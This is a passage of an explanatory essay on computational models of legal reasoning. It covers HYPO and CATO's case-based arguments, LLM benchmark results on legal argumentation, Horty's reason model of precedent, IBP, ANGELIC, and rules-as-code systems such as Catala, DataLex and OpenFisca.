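In *Compare and Contrast, A Test of Expertise*, Ashley and Rissland (1987) ran HYPO on facts from a real 1971 case. Crown Industries had developed a hydraulic power pack for automatic doors and accused a competitor, Kawneer, of stealing its secrets. But Crown had already sold the packs to five shops and disclosed information about them to a third party and to Kawneer. Of HYPO's dimensions, only the one about disclosure fully applied.

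HYPO then produced an argument for each side in three steps:

1. Kawneer cites *Midland-Ross* and *Yokana*, in which the plaintiffs had also disclosed their secrets to outsiders, and lost.
2. Crown distinguishes *Midland-Ross*, because that plaintiff told 100 outsiders and Crown told fewer than ten. It also cites a counterexample, *Data General*, in which the plaintiff won despite telling 6,000.
3. Kawneer distinguishes *Data General*, because the outsiders there had agreed to keep the secret and Crown's had not.

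Each move comes from a simple operation. HYPO cites *Midland-Ross* because it is among the closest precedents that the defendant won. It compares two cases on a shared dimension to find the contrast between 100 outsiders and fewer than ten, and it looks for an unshared dimension to find the flaw in *Data General*. If the opponent has a more on-point precedent, HYPO can cite that too.

### Hypothetical cases

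HYPO is named for its use of hypotheticals. Ashley and Rissland call the restricted-disclosure dimension a near miss for Crown because the facts satisfy only some of its prerequisites. The missing fact is a promise of confidentiality. HYPO can suggest a version of the case in which the outsiders made that promise, and then argue the case again.

*Data General* now shares two dimensions with Crown's case, disclosure and restriction, while *Midland-Ross* still shares only disclosure, so *Data General* is more on point. When Kawneer cites *Midland-Ross*, Crown can reply with a closer precedent that the plaintiff won. By comparing the two lattices, HYPO can infer that the balance has shifted towards Crown. Crown's lawyer can see from this that it is worth searching the files for confidentiality agreements, and Kawneer's lawyer can see that such agreements would hurt Kawneer's case.

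This resembles the change test, since the user alters a fact and sees the effect. But HYPO doesn't reach a verdict, so the user sees how the strength of each side's argument changes.

### CATO

Ashley moved to Pittsburgh in 1989, where he and his student Vincent Aleven built CATO to teach law students how to distinguish cases. CATO had 148 cases and replaced dimensions with 26 factors, each of which is either present or absent and always favours the same side.

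Factors make cases easier to compare but lose information. The number of outsiders, which HYPO records, is replaced by the factor "secrets disclosed to outsiders", which is present whether the plaintiff told seven people or 6,000, so Crown could no longer argue that *Midland-Ross* involved far more disclosure. Someone also has to decide beforehand at what point a fact starts to favour the defendant. In HYPO the parties could argue about this, but in CATO, as Bench-Capon points out, the analyst who describes the case has already decided it.

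A sample dispute in Zhang, Gray and colleagues' *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention* shows how an argument from factors works. A and B stand for the two precedents.

| | New case | A (plaintiff won) | B (defendant won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors for the plaintiff | Agreed not to disclose; security measures; outsider disclosures restricted; restricted materials used; knew information was confidential | Agreed not to disclose; security measures; brought tools; competitive advantage; identical products | Agreed not to disclose; security measures; knew information was confidential |
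| Factors for the defendant | Disclosure in negotiations; secrets disclosed to outsiders | None | Agreement not specific; employee sole developer |

The plaintiff cites A because there, as in the new case, the defendant had signed a non-disclosure agreement and the plaintiff had taken security measures. The defendant replies that A's plaintiff had three other strengths that this one lacks and, unlike this one, had not disclosed its secrets in negotiations or to outsiders. The defendant also cites B, which the plaintiff lost and which shares one more factor with the new case than A does. In rebuttal, the plaintiff says that B's agreement didn't specify what was confidential and that the employee in B had developed the product alone. Neither is true in the new case. The new plaintiff also has two strengths that B's plaintiff lacked, because the outsiders had to keep the secret and the defendant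 used restricted materials.

CATO also introduced a hierarchy that links factors to broader concerns, and those concerns to five legal issues, such as whether the information was valuable. Parties can use it to argue about how much a difference between cases matters. A party can downplay a missing factor if another factor in the new case supports the same conclusion, and the opponent can emphasise its absence if no other factor does.

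The factor "competitive advantage" is present in A but not in the new case. It applies when the plaintiff's information saved the defendant time or money, and it bears on whether the information was valuable and whether the defendant used it. The plaintiff can rightly downplay its absence because the restricted materials also show use, while the defendant can rightly emphasise its absence because no other factor in the new case shows value. Ashley and Aleven's *Reasoning Symbolically About Partially Matched Cases* (1997) describes CATO as generating "alternative interpretations" of similarities and differences.

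AcaWiki's *Evaluating a learning environment for case-based argumentation skills*, a summary of the main evaluation, reports that graders who didn't know which answers were CATO's ranked it among the best in the class on a test of argument skills, but below average at writing memos. The summary also notes that the evaluation doesn't explain how the developers arrived at the hierarchy. This omission matters because the hierarchy's links determine which differences a party can explain away.

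### Who picks the winner?

HYPO and CATO construct the best arguments they can for both sides and leave the decision to someone else, as their designers intended. Ashley and Rissland write that the output of such a program "must be viewed as presenting alternatives", and Ashley thought that a program that deduced "the answer" from legal rules would misrepresent how lawyers use those rules.

HYPO's reasons accurately describe the search that found them. The lattice fully and accurately explains why HYPO cited *Midland-Ross*, and with different facts HYPO would have cited something else. But if Kawneer wins against Crown, the lattice doesn't explain why. The three-step argument fails the recomputation test as an explanation of the verdict, because two careful readers could accept every statement in it and still favour different sides.

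The court ruled against Crown and relied on *Midland-Ross*, the same precedent that HYPO had selected for the defence. It held that selling the packs was a public disclosure, which defeated the claim even if an engineer would have had to take a pack apart to discover the secrets. On that view, it hardly matters how many customers Crown had. HYPO had based an argument for Crown on the number of customers, and its rebuttal for Kawneer dealt only with *Data General*. The program's output did not include the ground on which the court could dismiss that argument.

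One could object that HYPO does judge the strength of arguments. If all the closest precedents favour one side, Ashley says that the decision is clear. Researchers later tested this by using a version of HYPO to predict the outcomes of more than 180 trade secret cases. Bench-Capon reports that it was right in 93% of the cases for which it gave an opinion, but it gave none in 50. So the precedents often do point one way, and a judge who follows them is adding little. In roughly a quarter of the cases, however, the program had no answer, and those are presumably the ones in which the parties most need to know why they lost. (Later programs go further and compute a verdict from the factors.)

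A judge who disliked Crown could also misuse such a program by copying Kawneer's half of the output into an opinion. Every citation would be accurate, but the opinion would still be a post-hoc rationalisation. Publishing the whole output would help somewhat, because Crown could then see which of its arguments the judge had ignored.

### Can language models make these arguments?

Programs like HYPO require a lot of labor because people have to describe every case by hand. Gray, Zhang and Ashley found in *Generating Case-Based Legal Arguments with LLMs* (2025) that language models could write basic arguments of this kind if the prompt set out the steps.

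Zhang and colleagues then tested eight models in May 2025 on invented trade secret disputes, each with a new case and two precedents already described in factors. There were 30 disputes in each of three tests. A further model, GPT-4.1, extracted the factors that each argument mentioned, so that the researchers could compare them with the input. (The "faithfulness" in their title means not inventing factors, which is different from reporting what produced a verdict.)

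When the cases did share factors, the models rarely invented any. They wrongly asserted from less than one to about ten factors for every 100 in the input. They left out far more factors than they invented. In the standard test, GPT-4o mentioned 85% of the available factors and GPT-4o-mini mentioned 42%.

In the hardest test, the new case had nothing in common with either precedent, and the prompt instructed the models to say so and stop. GPT-4o did this in 26 of 30 disputes, Qwen's QwQ in 17, Llama 4 Maverick in 15, and three other models in none. A version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its visible reasoning that it should stop if there were no common factors, then claimed that two factors were present in both cases. HYPO cannot make this mistake, because its lattice excludes any precedent that shares no dimension with the new case.

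In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can use CATO's hierarchy. They generated pairs of cases with four factors each, and a conventional program worked out the correct answers from formal rules. The models had to list the distinctions between the cases, judge whether a given distinction was significant, and find all the significant ones. A distinction is significant if a party can emphasise it and the opponent cannot downplay it. Each task had 253 problems, and the table gives the percentage each model got right.

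| Model | List distinctions | Judge one distinction | Find all significant ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 | 92.1 | 23.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 85.8 | 21.7 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 100 | 78.7 | 34.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100 | 77.1 | 22.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 64.8 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | 100 | 30.0 | 0.0 |

The last column is low partly because the scoring is strict. A model that misses one significant distinction gets no credit for the others, so small errors add up. For GPT-5, this can't be the whole explanation. Two cases with four factors each can have at most eight distinctions, and a model that judged each one correctly 92% of the time, with independent errors, would get all eight right about half the time:

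$$0.92^8 \approx 0.51.$$

GPT-5 scored 23%. Tracking many paths through the hierarchy at once seems harder than following one. In one problem, gpt-oss-120b classified "identical products" as a significant distinction because it missed another factor, "invasive techniques", that supported the same issue by a different path.

The paper's title refers to the finding that models wrote more reasoning before wrong answers than before right ones. GPT-5 used an average of 4,456 tokens (pieces of text) when it misjudged a single distinction and 3,081 when it was right. The paper calls this pattern consistent, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did the opposite by a small margin. The pattern also doesn't show that long reasoning causes errors, since harder problems probably lead to both. Qwen3 did much better with reasoning than without it.

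These models all date from August 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the exact scores are out of date. The tests also did not require the models to read real cases. *CourtReasoner* (2025), a benchmark based on US court opinions, required models to argue both sides of real disputes, and more than 60% of the outputs from leading models contained invalid arguments.

Some researchers are now combining the two approaches. *Mitigating Manipulation and Enhancing Persuasion* (Zhang and Ashley, 2025) proposes a system of several cooperating models meant to reduce invented facts and to decline to argue when no argument is tenable. *Employing LLMs and GenAI to Model Case-based Legal Argumentation* (Ashley, 2026) calls the older, hand-built programs "passé" but still uses their argument patterns in prompts. It also suggests having language models identify the factors in a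 case and their magnitudes. This would save much of the labor that a program like CATO requires, but the model would then classify the facts, which CATO left to a human analyst, and an error would change which precedents each side could cite.

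## How can precedents yield a verdict together with its reasons?

To get from arguments like HYPO's and CATO's to a verdict, a program needs a way to tell when one side has won. The philosopher John Horty proposed an influential one, now called the reason model, in *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent* (2011). A court that decides a contested case has reasons for both sides and treats the winner's as weightier. On Horty's account, this ranking binds later courts, which can decide a new case either way as long as they don't contradict earlier rankings.

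### The reason model

Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, sets out the definitions compactly. A case $c$ has three parts: the set $X$ of factors present, the winning side $s$, and the court's reason $R$, which consists of one or more factors in $X$ that favour the winner. Let $X^{\bar s}$ be the factors in $X$ that favour the loser, and let $F^s$ be all the factors that could ever favour the winner. The case then ranks one set of factors, $U$, below another, $V$, under this condition:

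$$U <_c V \iff U \subseteq X^{\bar s} \;\text{ and }\; R \subseteq V \subseteq F^s.$$

So the factors that favored the loser in that case, separately or together, rank below the court's reason $R$ and below any stronger reason formed by adding more of the winner's factors to $R$.

A collection of precedents is inconsistent if one case ranks reason $U$ below reason $V$ and another ranks $V$ below $U$. If the collection is consistent, a court may decide a new case for one side on a particular reason as long as adding that decision keeps it consistent. If only one side has such a reason, the court must decide for that side. If both sides do, the court may decide either way.

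### Animals on aeroplanes

Mullins illustrates the model with passengers who claim an airline discriminated against them by refusing to let them bring an animal on board. Suppose there are two precedents.

| | For the passenger | For the airline | Winner | Court's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crocodile case | On a leash or in a cage | Safety or hygiene risk | Airline | The risk |
| First dog case | On a leash or in a cage; assistance animal | Safety or hygiene risk | Passenger | Assistance animal |

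In the crocodile case, the court ranked risk above restraint. The court in the first dog case therefore couldn't find for the passenger merely because the dog was on a leash. It could find for the passenger because the dog, unlike the crocodile, was an assistance animal, and in doing so it ranked being an assistance animal above risk.

A third passenger now arrives with an assistance dog that poses a risk and is not on a leash. The only reason available to the airline is the risk. The passenger must win because the court in the first dog case ranked being an assistance animal above risk, and a decision for the airline would contradict that ranking.

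Now suppose the third passenger also failed to tell the airline about the dog in advance. Neither precedent involved a lack of notice, so no court has ranked it. The precedents therefore allow a court to decide for the airline on that ground, or for the passenger because the dog is an assistance animal.

In the forced case, the reasons pass the recomputation test because anyone with the two precedents and the facts will reach the same verdict. They also pass the change test, because a different reason from the earlier court could have changed the verdict in a later stranger's case. If the first dog court had given as its reason "an assistance animal on a leash", it would have ranked only that combination above risk. The third passenger's dog had no leash, so the airline could have won even without the problem about notice.

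Horty contrasts this with the result model, which depends only on the facts and outcomes of past cases, not on what the courts said. A precedent then forces a verdict only if the new case is at least as strong for the winning side, meaning it has all the factors that favored the winner and no new ones that favor the loser. The unleashed dog's owner lacks one of the factors that favored the first owner, so the result model leaves the case open whatever the first court said.

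In open cases, the court must choose the verdict, and the reason model only checks that the court's reason is compatible with the precedents. A judge who simply dislikes dogs could cite the lack of notice and pass this check. This would have some drawback for the judge, because the new ranking would bind later courts in cases where the judge might like the dog.

### What if a later court rewrites the reason?

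Courts sometimes reinterpret an earlier court's reason. English law once barred employees from holding their employer liable for injuries caused by a fellow employee. Before this doctrine was abolished, the House of Lords avoided it by reading the old precedents as applying only to employees engaged in the same activity. In the airline example, a court that didn't want unleashed dogs in the cabin could say that the first dog case had really been about a *leashed* assistance dog.

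Mullins proves that this practice, if unlimited, turns the reason model into the result model. A court can keep adding the winner's other factors to the reason in each precedent until every precedent stands only for its own full set of facts. At that point, the reasons courts wrote down add no constraint. The legal realist Karl Llewellyn had long before noticed the extreme version, in which a court confines a case to its particular facts.

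Mullins defends the model with qualifications. Distinguishing a precedent adds a ranking to the collection and keeps the old ones, but narrowing a precedent deletes rankings. Mullins therefore regards narrowing as a limited kind of overruling, perhaps best left to courts with the power to overrule. Later cases also make narrowing harder. Suppose a second court had found for the owner of an unleashed assistance dog with its own ticket, again because the dog was an assistance animal. A later court could no longer explain both decisions by the leash. It could give each precedent a different narrow reason, but Mullins thinks this would look opportunistic, and prefers to treat it as hard to justify rather than formally forbidden.

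Somebody therefore has to decide which version of each reason to enter into a program, and the choice can determine the verdict. Other recent work deals with precedents that contradict each other, which the basic model assumes do not exist. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) represents overruled decisions and decisions made *per incuriam*, meaning in ignorance of a binding authority. Its model can discard a decision that ignored a higher court's precedent. In an earlier model, one such decision could stop the whole collection of precedents from forcing a verdict. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) uses the dates of the decisions and the hierarchy of courts to resolve conflicts. These additions bring the model closer to how lawyers treat authorities, and a derivation can include the reason for disregarding a precedent.

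### Splitting a case into issues

The reason model also leaves too many cases open. Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2021) show this in *Precedential Constraint* with an example from trade secret law. In one precedent, the plaintiff won because it had taken security measures, although competitors could have worked out the secret by taking the product apart (reverse engineering). In another, the plaintiff had told outsiders the secret but won because they had to keep it. A new plaintiff has both strengths and both weaknesses. It should clearly win, since each strength has already outweighed the corresponding weakness. But the model still lets the defendant win, because no court has weighed the two weaknesses *together*.

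More precedents won't fix this, because CATO's 13 factors for each side allow $2^{13}\times 2^{13}$, or about 67 million, combinations, far more than any collection of cases could cover.

A program that predates the reason model had already found a way round the problem. In *Combining Case-Based and Model-Based Reasoning for Predicting the Outcome of Legal Cases*, Brüninghaus and Ashley (2003) introduced Issue-Based Prediction, or IBP. It breaks a case into the legal questions that a court must answer and uses precedents only within each question. For trade secrets, the questions fit together as follows:

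$$\text{plaintiff wins} \iff V \land S \land \bigl(M \lor (U \land C)\bigr).$$

Here $V$ means that the information was valuable, $S$ that the plaintiff kept it secret, $M$ that the defendant used improper means to get it, $U$ that the defendant used the information, and $C$ that the two had a confidential relationship. This structure comes from the Restatement of Torts, an authoritative summary of American law. Each of the five issues involves only five to seven of CATO's factors.

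*Issue-Based Prediction Basics*, the documentation for an open-source version, describes how the program answers each question:

1. If the case contains no factors relevant to the issue, the program uses a default where there is one. For example, it assumes that the information was valuable unless someone disputes it.
2. If all the relevant factors favour one side, that side wins the issue.
3. If the factors conflict, the program looks for precedents with the same relevant factors. If one side won them all, that side wins the issue.
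4. If the precedents are split, the program tries to explain away the ones that the defendant won. It can do this when the cases differ in a "knock-out" factor, such as disclosing the secret in a public forum. If any remain unexplained, the defendant wins the issue.
5. If there are no such precedents, the program drops one of the plaintiff's factors at a time and searches again. A plaintiff who would win with any one strength missing should also win with all of them. If the searches don't all favour the plaintiff, the program gives no answer on that issue.

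The formula then combines the answers into a verdict.

*Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery*, a 1987 dispute over a cocktail recipe, shows the benefit. Bench-Capon and Atkinson list its factors and those of five other cases, which can serve as a small set of precedents.

| Issue | For the plaintiff | For the defendant | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuable | Unique product | Could be reverse-engineered | Plaintiffs won both precedents with these factors |
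| Kept secret | Security measures | None | Nothing on the other side |
| Used | None | None | Default for the plaintiff |
| Confidential relationship | Defendant knew it was confidential | Disclosed in negotiations | Plaintiffs won all three precedents with these factors |

The plaintiff didn't need to show improper means, because use and a confidential relationship were enough. The plaintiff therefore wins, as Mason did. The reason model leaves *Mason* open when applied to whole cases, because no single precedent covers its full combination of factors.

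The derivation differs from the court's reasoning on one point. In the table, the recipe is valuable because it was unique, even though others could have reverse-engineered it. Bench-Capon and Atkinson say in a footnote that the court seems to have relied on the security measures instead. The program would have reached the right verdict on a ground the court apparently didn't use, and it would have reported that ground faithfully.

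Brüninghaus and Ashley tested IBP on 186 cases by predicting the outcome of each from all the others. It was right in 170, wrong in 15 and made no prediction in one. Splitting the cases into issues produced 43 more correct predictions and six more errors than the predictive version of HYPO, which used whole cases.

Judges also reason in steps, and the reason model has begun to incorporate this. *Rule-based Classifier Models* (2025) takes up an older proposal that the intermediate rules in an opinion, such as a rule about what makes information valuable, should constrain later cases just as the final outcome does.

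### ANGELIC

IBP consults its precedents every time it decides a case. In the ANGELIC method, which Latifa Al-Abdulkarim, Katie Atkinson and Trevor Bench-Capon developed at the University of Liverpool, an analyst reads the precedents beforehand and distils them into a tree. Factors are at the bottom, the legal issues are near the top, and the verdict is at the very top. Every node above the factors has acceptance conditions, which determine whether to accept it given the nodes directly below. In a tree for trade secrets, some of the conditions amount to this:

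- The plaintiff wins if the defendant misappropriated a secret, unless the employee who took it had developed it alone.
- Information is valuable if it is useful, unless it is known or available elsewhere.
- A plaintiff who told outsiders has not kept the secret from them, unless they had to keep it confidential.

The program works upwards from the factors, and the conditions it applies along the way form the derivation. It is a rule-based program much like the one for the British Nationality Act, except that its rules come from cases. The precedents affect the program only through the structure of the tree. For instance, if courts had favoured employers over employees who developed a secret alone, the first condition would have no exception. A losing party can see which condition was decisive but would have to consult the analyst's notes to learn which cases support it.

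In *ANGELIC Secrets*, Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon compare several programs on trade secret cases. They include Naive Bayes, a simple statistical method that learns from examples, as a baseline.

| Program | Cases | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HYPO, adapted to predict | 186 | 127 | 9 | 50 |
| Naive Bayes | 186 | 161 | 25 | 0 |
| IBP | 186 | 170 | 15 | 1 |
| First ANGELIC program | 32 | 25 | 7 | 0 |
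| ANGELIC Secrets | 32 | 29 | 3 | 0 |
| ANGELIC Secrets, after corrections | 32 | 31 | 1 | 0 |

The 32 cases are the publicly available ones from the larger set. The first ANGELIC program treated each factor as present or absent. ANGELIC Secrets places factors on seven scales from 0 to 10, which record how strongly each factor favours a side. CATO's analysts supplied the factors, but the researchers chose the positions on the scales according to their own view of the law. The scales fixed five of the first program's seven errors and introduced one new error.

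The corrections in the last row deserve some caution. After the program got three cases wrong, the researchers reread those opinions and found that the factors misdescribed two of the cases. In *Space Aero*, the description said that the plaintiff had taken no security measures, but the court had found its precautions "reasonably sufficient". With new descriptions, the program decided both cases correctly. The opinions support the changes well, but the researchers report rereading only the failures, so they would have missed any incorrect description that happened to produce the right verdict. The fairer figure is therefore 29 out of 32, which is about as good as IBP's result.

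The program's third error was in a suit by the Church of Scientology. The program found for the church because it had nondisclosure agreements and security measures and had restricted what outsiders could reveal. The church lost because the appeal court held that state law protected economic secrets but not religious ones. No factor covered that distinction, and the derivation contained no sign that anything was missing.

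The method has also worked outside trade secrets. In *Explainable AI Tools for Legal Reasoning About Cases*, Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023) applied it to Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a fair trial. They reported that the program matched 97% of the actual decisions on the first pass.

### Thresholds and weights

Under the Restatement, courts consider "the extent of measures taken" to guard a secret and how easily others could have duplicated the information. Both factors are matters of degree, so a program that represents them as degrees must at some point convert them into a yes-or-no verdict.

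Bench-Capon and Atkinson, in *Lessons From Implementing Factors with Magnitude*, built a program that gives nine of CATO's 26 factors a magnitude between 0 and 1. It also needs thresholds, which determine how much of something is enough, and weights, which determine how much one consideration counts against another. Both are tied to values, which in this literature means the purposes the law serves, such as rewarding useful inventions or discouraging underhand methods.

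In an invented example, a visitor left alone in an office searches the desk, finds drawings of a widget in an unlocked drawer and photographs them. A Chinese company makes something similar. The program starts with 0.6 for the plaintiff's security measures, 0.3 for how easily someone could reverse-engineer the widget, thresholds of 0.5 and equal weights. With these values, the plaintiff wins. The lawyers then argue about the numbers, and their changes accumulate.

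| Argument | Change | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| The Chinese company managed it, so reverse engineering can't be that hard | Ease of reverse engineering: 0.3 to 0.6 | Defendant |
| If it was so easy, why steal the drawings? | Threshold for reverse engineering: 0.5 to 0.8 | Plaintiff |
| The drawer wasn't even locked | Security measures: 0.6 to 0.4 | Defendant |
| Inventors deserve protection from people who rifle through drawers | Threshold for security: 0.5 to 0.3 | Plaintiff |
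| All's fair in business | Weight of legitimate methods: 1 to 3 | Defendant |

The events in the office are the same in every row, but the verdict changes five times. Lawyers could make any of these arguments in court, but no judge would write that security measures of 0.4 exceed a threshold of 0.3. Bench-Capon and Atkinson acknowledge that courts don't assign numbers to such things. Courts do rank them, as when a Supreme Court justice wrote that people expect more privacy in a mobile home than in a footlocker. An analyst then has to choose numbers that fit the ranking, and many different numbers would fit.

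The program is still faithful by construction. If it prints all its numbers, anyone can redo the calculation, and changing a number changes the verdict when it should. But the losing party gets a reason that no court has given and that is hard to challenge with legal authorities.

There is still a good case for the numbers. They let the parties argue separately about how far the plaintiff went and how far was enough, which CATO treated as a single question. Bench-Capon and Atkinson consider this important because dissenting judges sometimes disagree with the majority about only one of the two. Also, the exact value often doesn't matter. Any figure above the threshold has the same effect, so a program could translate the comparison back into ordinary legal language, such as "the precautions were adequate". Only seven of the program's 37 nodes use thresholds, and only one balances two considerations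 by weight.

Some judgments do state thresholds, but it isn't obvious that these bind later courts. In *Dimensions and Values for Reasoning with Legal Cases*, Bench-Capon and Atkinson discuss an example in which people move abroad and want to change the country where they pay tax. One court allows the change after an absence of 36 months, because that is longer than a year. The next person has been away for 18 months, and a stricter court wants to refuse because this is less than two years. Horty's extension of the reason model to degrees permitted the refusal, since 18 months is a weaker case for the change than 36. The philosopher Adam Rigoni objected that the first court had said a year was enough. If Horty is right, the stated threshold has no effect on later cases, and the reason model again reduces to the result model. Horty (2025) returns to the problem in *The Logic of Precedent*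 and concludes that degrees require a more refined ranking of reasons.

Trade-offs are harder to put back into legal language. Suppose that the tax decision also depends on how much of their income people still earn at home, and that a longer absence can make up for a larger share. Bench-Capon and Atkinson propose drawing a line between the two outcomes. With a minimum absence of 12 months, a simple version would allow the change if

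$$y < m\,(x-12),$$

where $x$ is the absence in months, $y$ is the percentage of income earned at home, and $m$ is the rate of exchange between them. Someone who has been away for 24 months and earns 30% at home fails if $m$ is 2, because the limit is 24%, and succeeds if $m$ is 3, because the limit is then 36%. A court might well say that a long absence can compensate for income at home, but this doesn't determine $m$. Past cases can narrow the range by showing which combinations succeeded, and within that range the analyst has to pick.

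A computer can choose the weights instead. Matthias Grabmair's program VJAP, described in *Predicting Trade Secret Case Outcomes Using Argument Schemes* (2017), balances a decision's effects on the values behind trade secret law and compares that balance with the trade-offs in precedents. It learns its weights from past cases by repeatedly adjusting them, predicts the outcome from a confidence score, and writes legal arguments for the prediction. The analyst no longer has to invent numbers, but part of the difficulty with Split-Up returns, because a weight chosen for helping to reproduce earlier outcomes can decide who wins when the arguments on each side are close.

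## What happens when governments run statutes as code?

The program for the British Nationality Act was a demonstration and did not decide anyone's citizenship. Since about 2015, governments have taken up the same idea, now called rules as code, and some use it to calculate what people owe or receive. They start from a statute, so they don't need to distil rules from precedents or choose weights, which ANGELIC and VJAP required. But someone still has to write the executable version, and governments differ on who writes it, when, and what legal force it has.

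### Who writes the executable version?

After a law has passed, public authorities, service providers and software vendors usually each translate it into code for their own systems, which duplicates work and produces inconsistent results, according to the OECD's *Consultation on the digital provision of law* (2026). (The OECD is an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that compares government policies.) An earlier OECD paper, *Cracking the Code* (Mohun and Roberts, 2020), proposed that governments instead write one official coded version alongside the text while they are making the rules.

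New Zealand has tried this with its law on rebates for rates, the local property tax. Apolitical's *New Zealand explores machine readable laws to transform government* describes how teams rewrote the law as a chain of logical steps, then as readable legislation, and finally as software. According to Digital Government Hub, the country's Better Rules teams include specialists in policy, law, business rules, programming and service design. Because they work on the legislation and the software at the same time, drafters can still fix the text. The nationality project also exposed a gap in the law on foundlings, but Parliament had already passed the Act.

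Most people who work on rules as code regard the text as the law and the code as an explanatory aid. The OECD also wants the text to stay binding, and wants the code to flag discretionary elements instead of turning them into fixed rules. A minority would make the code the official source. In *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, Diver describes a scenario in which drafters treat the code as authoritative and the public reads an ordinary-language version that a computer has generated from it.

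### Testing, advising and deciding

Drafters can code a bill before it becomes law and run invented cases through it to look for contradictions or for conditions that nobody could meet. Rapson, McLaughlin and colleagues (2025), in *Rules as Code for a More Transparent and Efficient Global Economy*, also recommend using code to simulate a policy's effects in advance. New Zealand's teams test drafts this way. In Jersey, Matthew Waddington, a senior legislative drafter, wants software to highlight the logic of a draft but not to automate any decisions.

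Australia uses coded rules to advise the public. GovCMS's *Rules as Code (RaC)*, a page from the federal government's website platform, reports that 13 agencies built 16 prototypes over 18 months in 2024 and 2025. Agencies can now add coded rules to their live websites, where visitors answer questions to find out how the rules apply to them.

A few countries go further and use code to decide cases. The Dutch tax authority calculates tax with rules written in RegelSpraak, a restricted form of Dutch in which every rule consists of a result and its conditions. Denmark tries to draft laws with simple rules and unambiguous terms so that agencies can process cases automatically. According to Diver, the programming language Catala was originally meant for applying French tax law. The OECD notes that Canada, France, Germany and Japan have explored coded rules. Austria's *Law as Code* (2025) project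 is working on the technical foundations for using such rules in public administration.

How much harm a mistake does depends on how the code is used. A mistake in a test may only waste a few hours of a drafter's time, but mistaken advice can discourage people from claiming money they are entitled to, and a mistaken decision stands unless somebody appeals.

### Catala

Statutes usually state a general rule before its exceptions, which sometimes come many pages later. Programmers tend to list the special cases first. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) introduces a programming language that keeps the statute's order.

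Their main example is section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code. It exempts the profit on the sale of a home from income tax if the seller has owned the home and lived there for at least two of the previous five years. Paragraph (b)(1) limits the exemption to $250,000. Paragraph (b)(2)(A) raises the limit to $500,000 for married couples who file a joint tax return and meet certain conditions. In slightly simplified Catala, the two paragraphs become two separate definitions:

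```
label general_limit
definition limit equals $250,000

exception general_limit
definition limit
  under condition joint_return and spouses_qualify
  consequence equals $500,000
```

A single woman who sells her home at a $400,000 profit pays tax on $150,000 of it. A married couple who make the same profit and meet the conditions pay no tax on it, and the derivation shows that their higher limit comes from (b)(2)(A).

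To find the limit, the program uses the general rule unless an exception applies, in which case it uses the exception's value. This is a form of default logic, in which a conclusion holds unless something defeats it. If two exceptions apply and neither has priority, the program stops with an error. The error is useful because silently picking one exception would settle a conflict that the legislature had left open.

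Other paragraphs are harder to code. Under (b)(3), people lose the exemption if they used it for another sale in the previous two years. Under (b)(4), a widow who has not remarried and sells within two years of her husband's death gets the $500,000 limit if the couple met the conditions of (b)(2)(A) immediately before he died. The program has to apply (b)(2)(A) to a date in the past. Catala handles this with reusable groups of rules called scopes, which let the code for one paragraph apply another paragraph's rules to different facts.

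Merigoux and colleagues proved mathematically that the core steps in turning Catala into runnable code are correct. The proof doesn't cover whether the Catala code matches the statute. To guard against mismatches, a lawyer and a programmer write the code together and put the code for each paragraph of the statute next to its text. When Catala's designers coded the rules for French family benefits, they found a bug in the government's program.

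### DataLex

*Explainable AI (XAI) in Rules as Code (RaC)* (Mowbray, Chung and Greenleaf, 2022) describes DataLex, a system from AustLII, a free online library of Australian law. DataLex's language, yscript, is close enough to English that lawyers can write and check the rules without programmers.

A DataLex program records both the content of a provision and its structure. For instance, section 114(1) of the Australian Patents Act applies if its paragraphs (a), (b) and (c) all apply, and paragraph (a) depends on whether "a complete specification has been amended". If the user selects "Why?" when asked about such an amendment, the program shows that the answer is needed to decide whether paragraph (a) applies, which is needed to decide whether section 114 applies. Selecting "How?" shows the grounds for a conclusion, much as typing "how" did in the nationality program.

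Two further options let users run the change test on their own cases. "What if?" shows what follows from a trial answer. "Forget?" deletes an earlier answer and re-evaluates every conclusion that relied on it.

DataLex builds its questions and explanations from the coded sections while it runs, and builds the final report the same way. Swartout worried that explanations written separately from the code could stop matching it, which can't happen here.

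Mowbray and colleagues would like legislatures to go further and enact text that is also code. In their ylegis format, each clause contains a single proposition, and formal connectors such as "and:" and "or:" join the clauses. A converter turns this text into a first draft of yscript that can run immediately. They demonstrate it on a section of the New South Wales Hairdressers Act.

Diver worries that code resembling ordinary legislation will mislead people about how much room it leaves for interpretation. Billi, Parenti and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Prompts and Memories for Accessible Symbolic Applications*, have the opposite concern, that the output of many rule-based programs is too technical for laypeople. They use language models to translate it into plain language. The translation may well help a claimant, but it is a separate text that can differ from the derivation, so an agency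 that provides one should provide the derivation too.

### OpenFisca

The Australian agencies used OpenFisca for their prototypes. It began in France in 2011 and is mainly for calculating taxes and benefits. OpenFisca represents these as a network of variables, such as a person's age or a household's savings in a given month. The user supplies some of the variables, and the program calculates the others with Python formulas. Legal limits and rates are in separate tables with dates.

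The heating grant shows how this works. If the grant is £200, its formula could be

$$\text{grant} = 200 \times [\text{age} \ge 66] \times [\text{savings} < \text{limit}] \times [\text{lives at home}],$$

where each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. The woman with £4,000 in savings gets $200\times1\times1\times1 = £200$. Her neighbour, who has £9,000, gets $200\times1\times0\times1 = £0$. If the council raises the savings limit in January, somebody adds the new figure and its date to the table. The program then uses the old limit for December and the new one for January, without any change to the formula.

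Because the formula is simple arithmetic, OpenFisca can apply it to thousands of households at once, so an analyst can estimate the cost of a higher limit before the council votes on it. OpenFisca can also list the intermediate values behind a result, which would show the neighbour that his savings were the problem. But it organises the law by quantities, and a single formula may combine several provisions, so he may not be able to tell from the list which provision to challenge.

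### One rule for each provision

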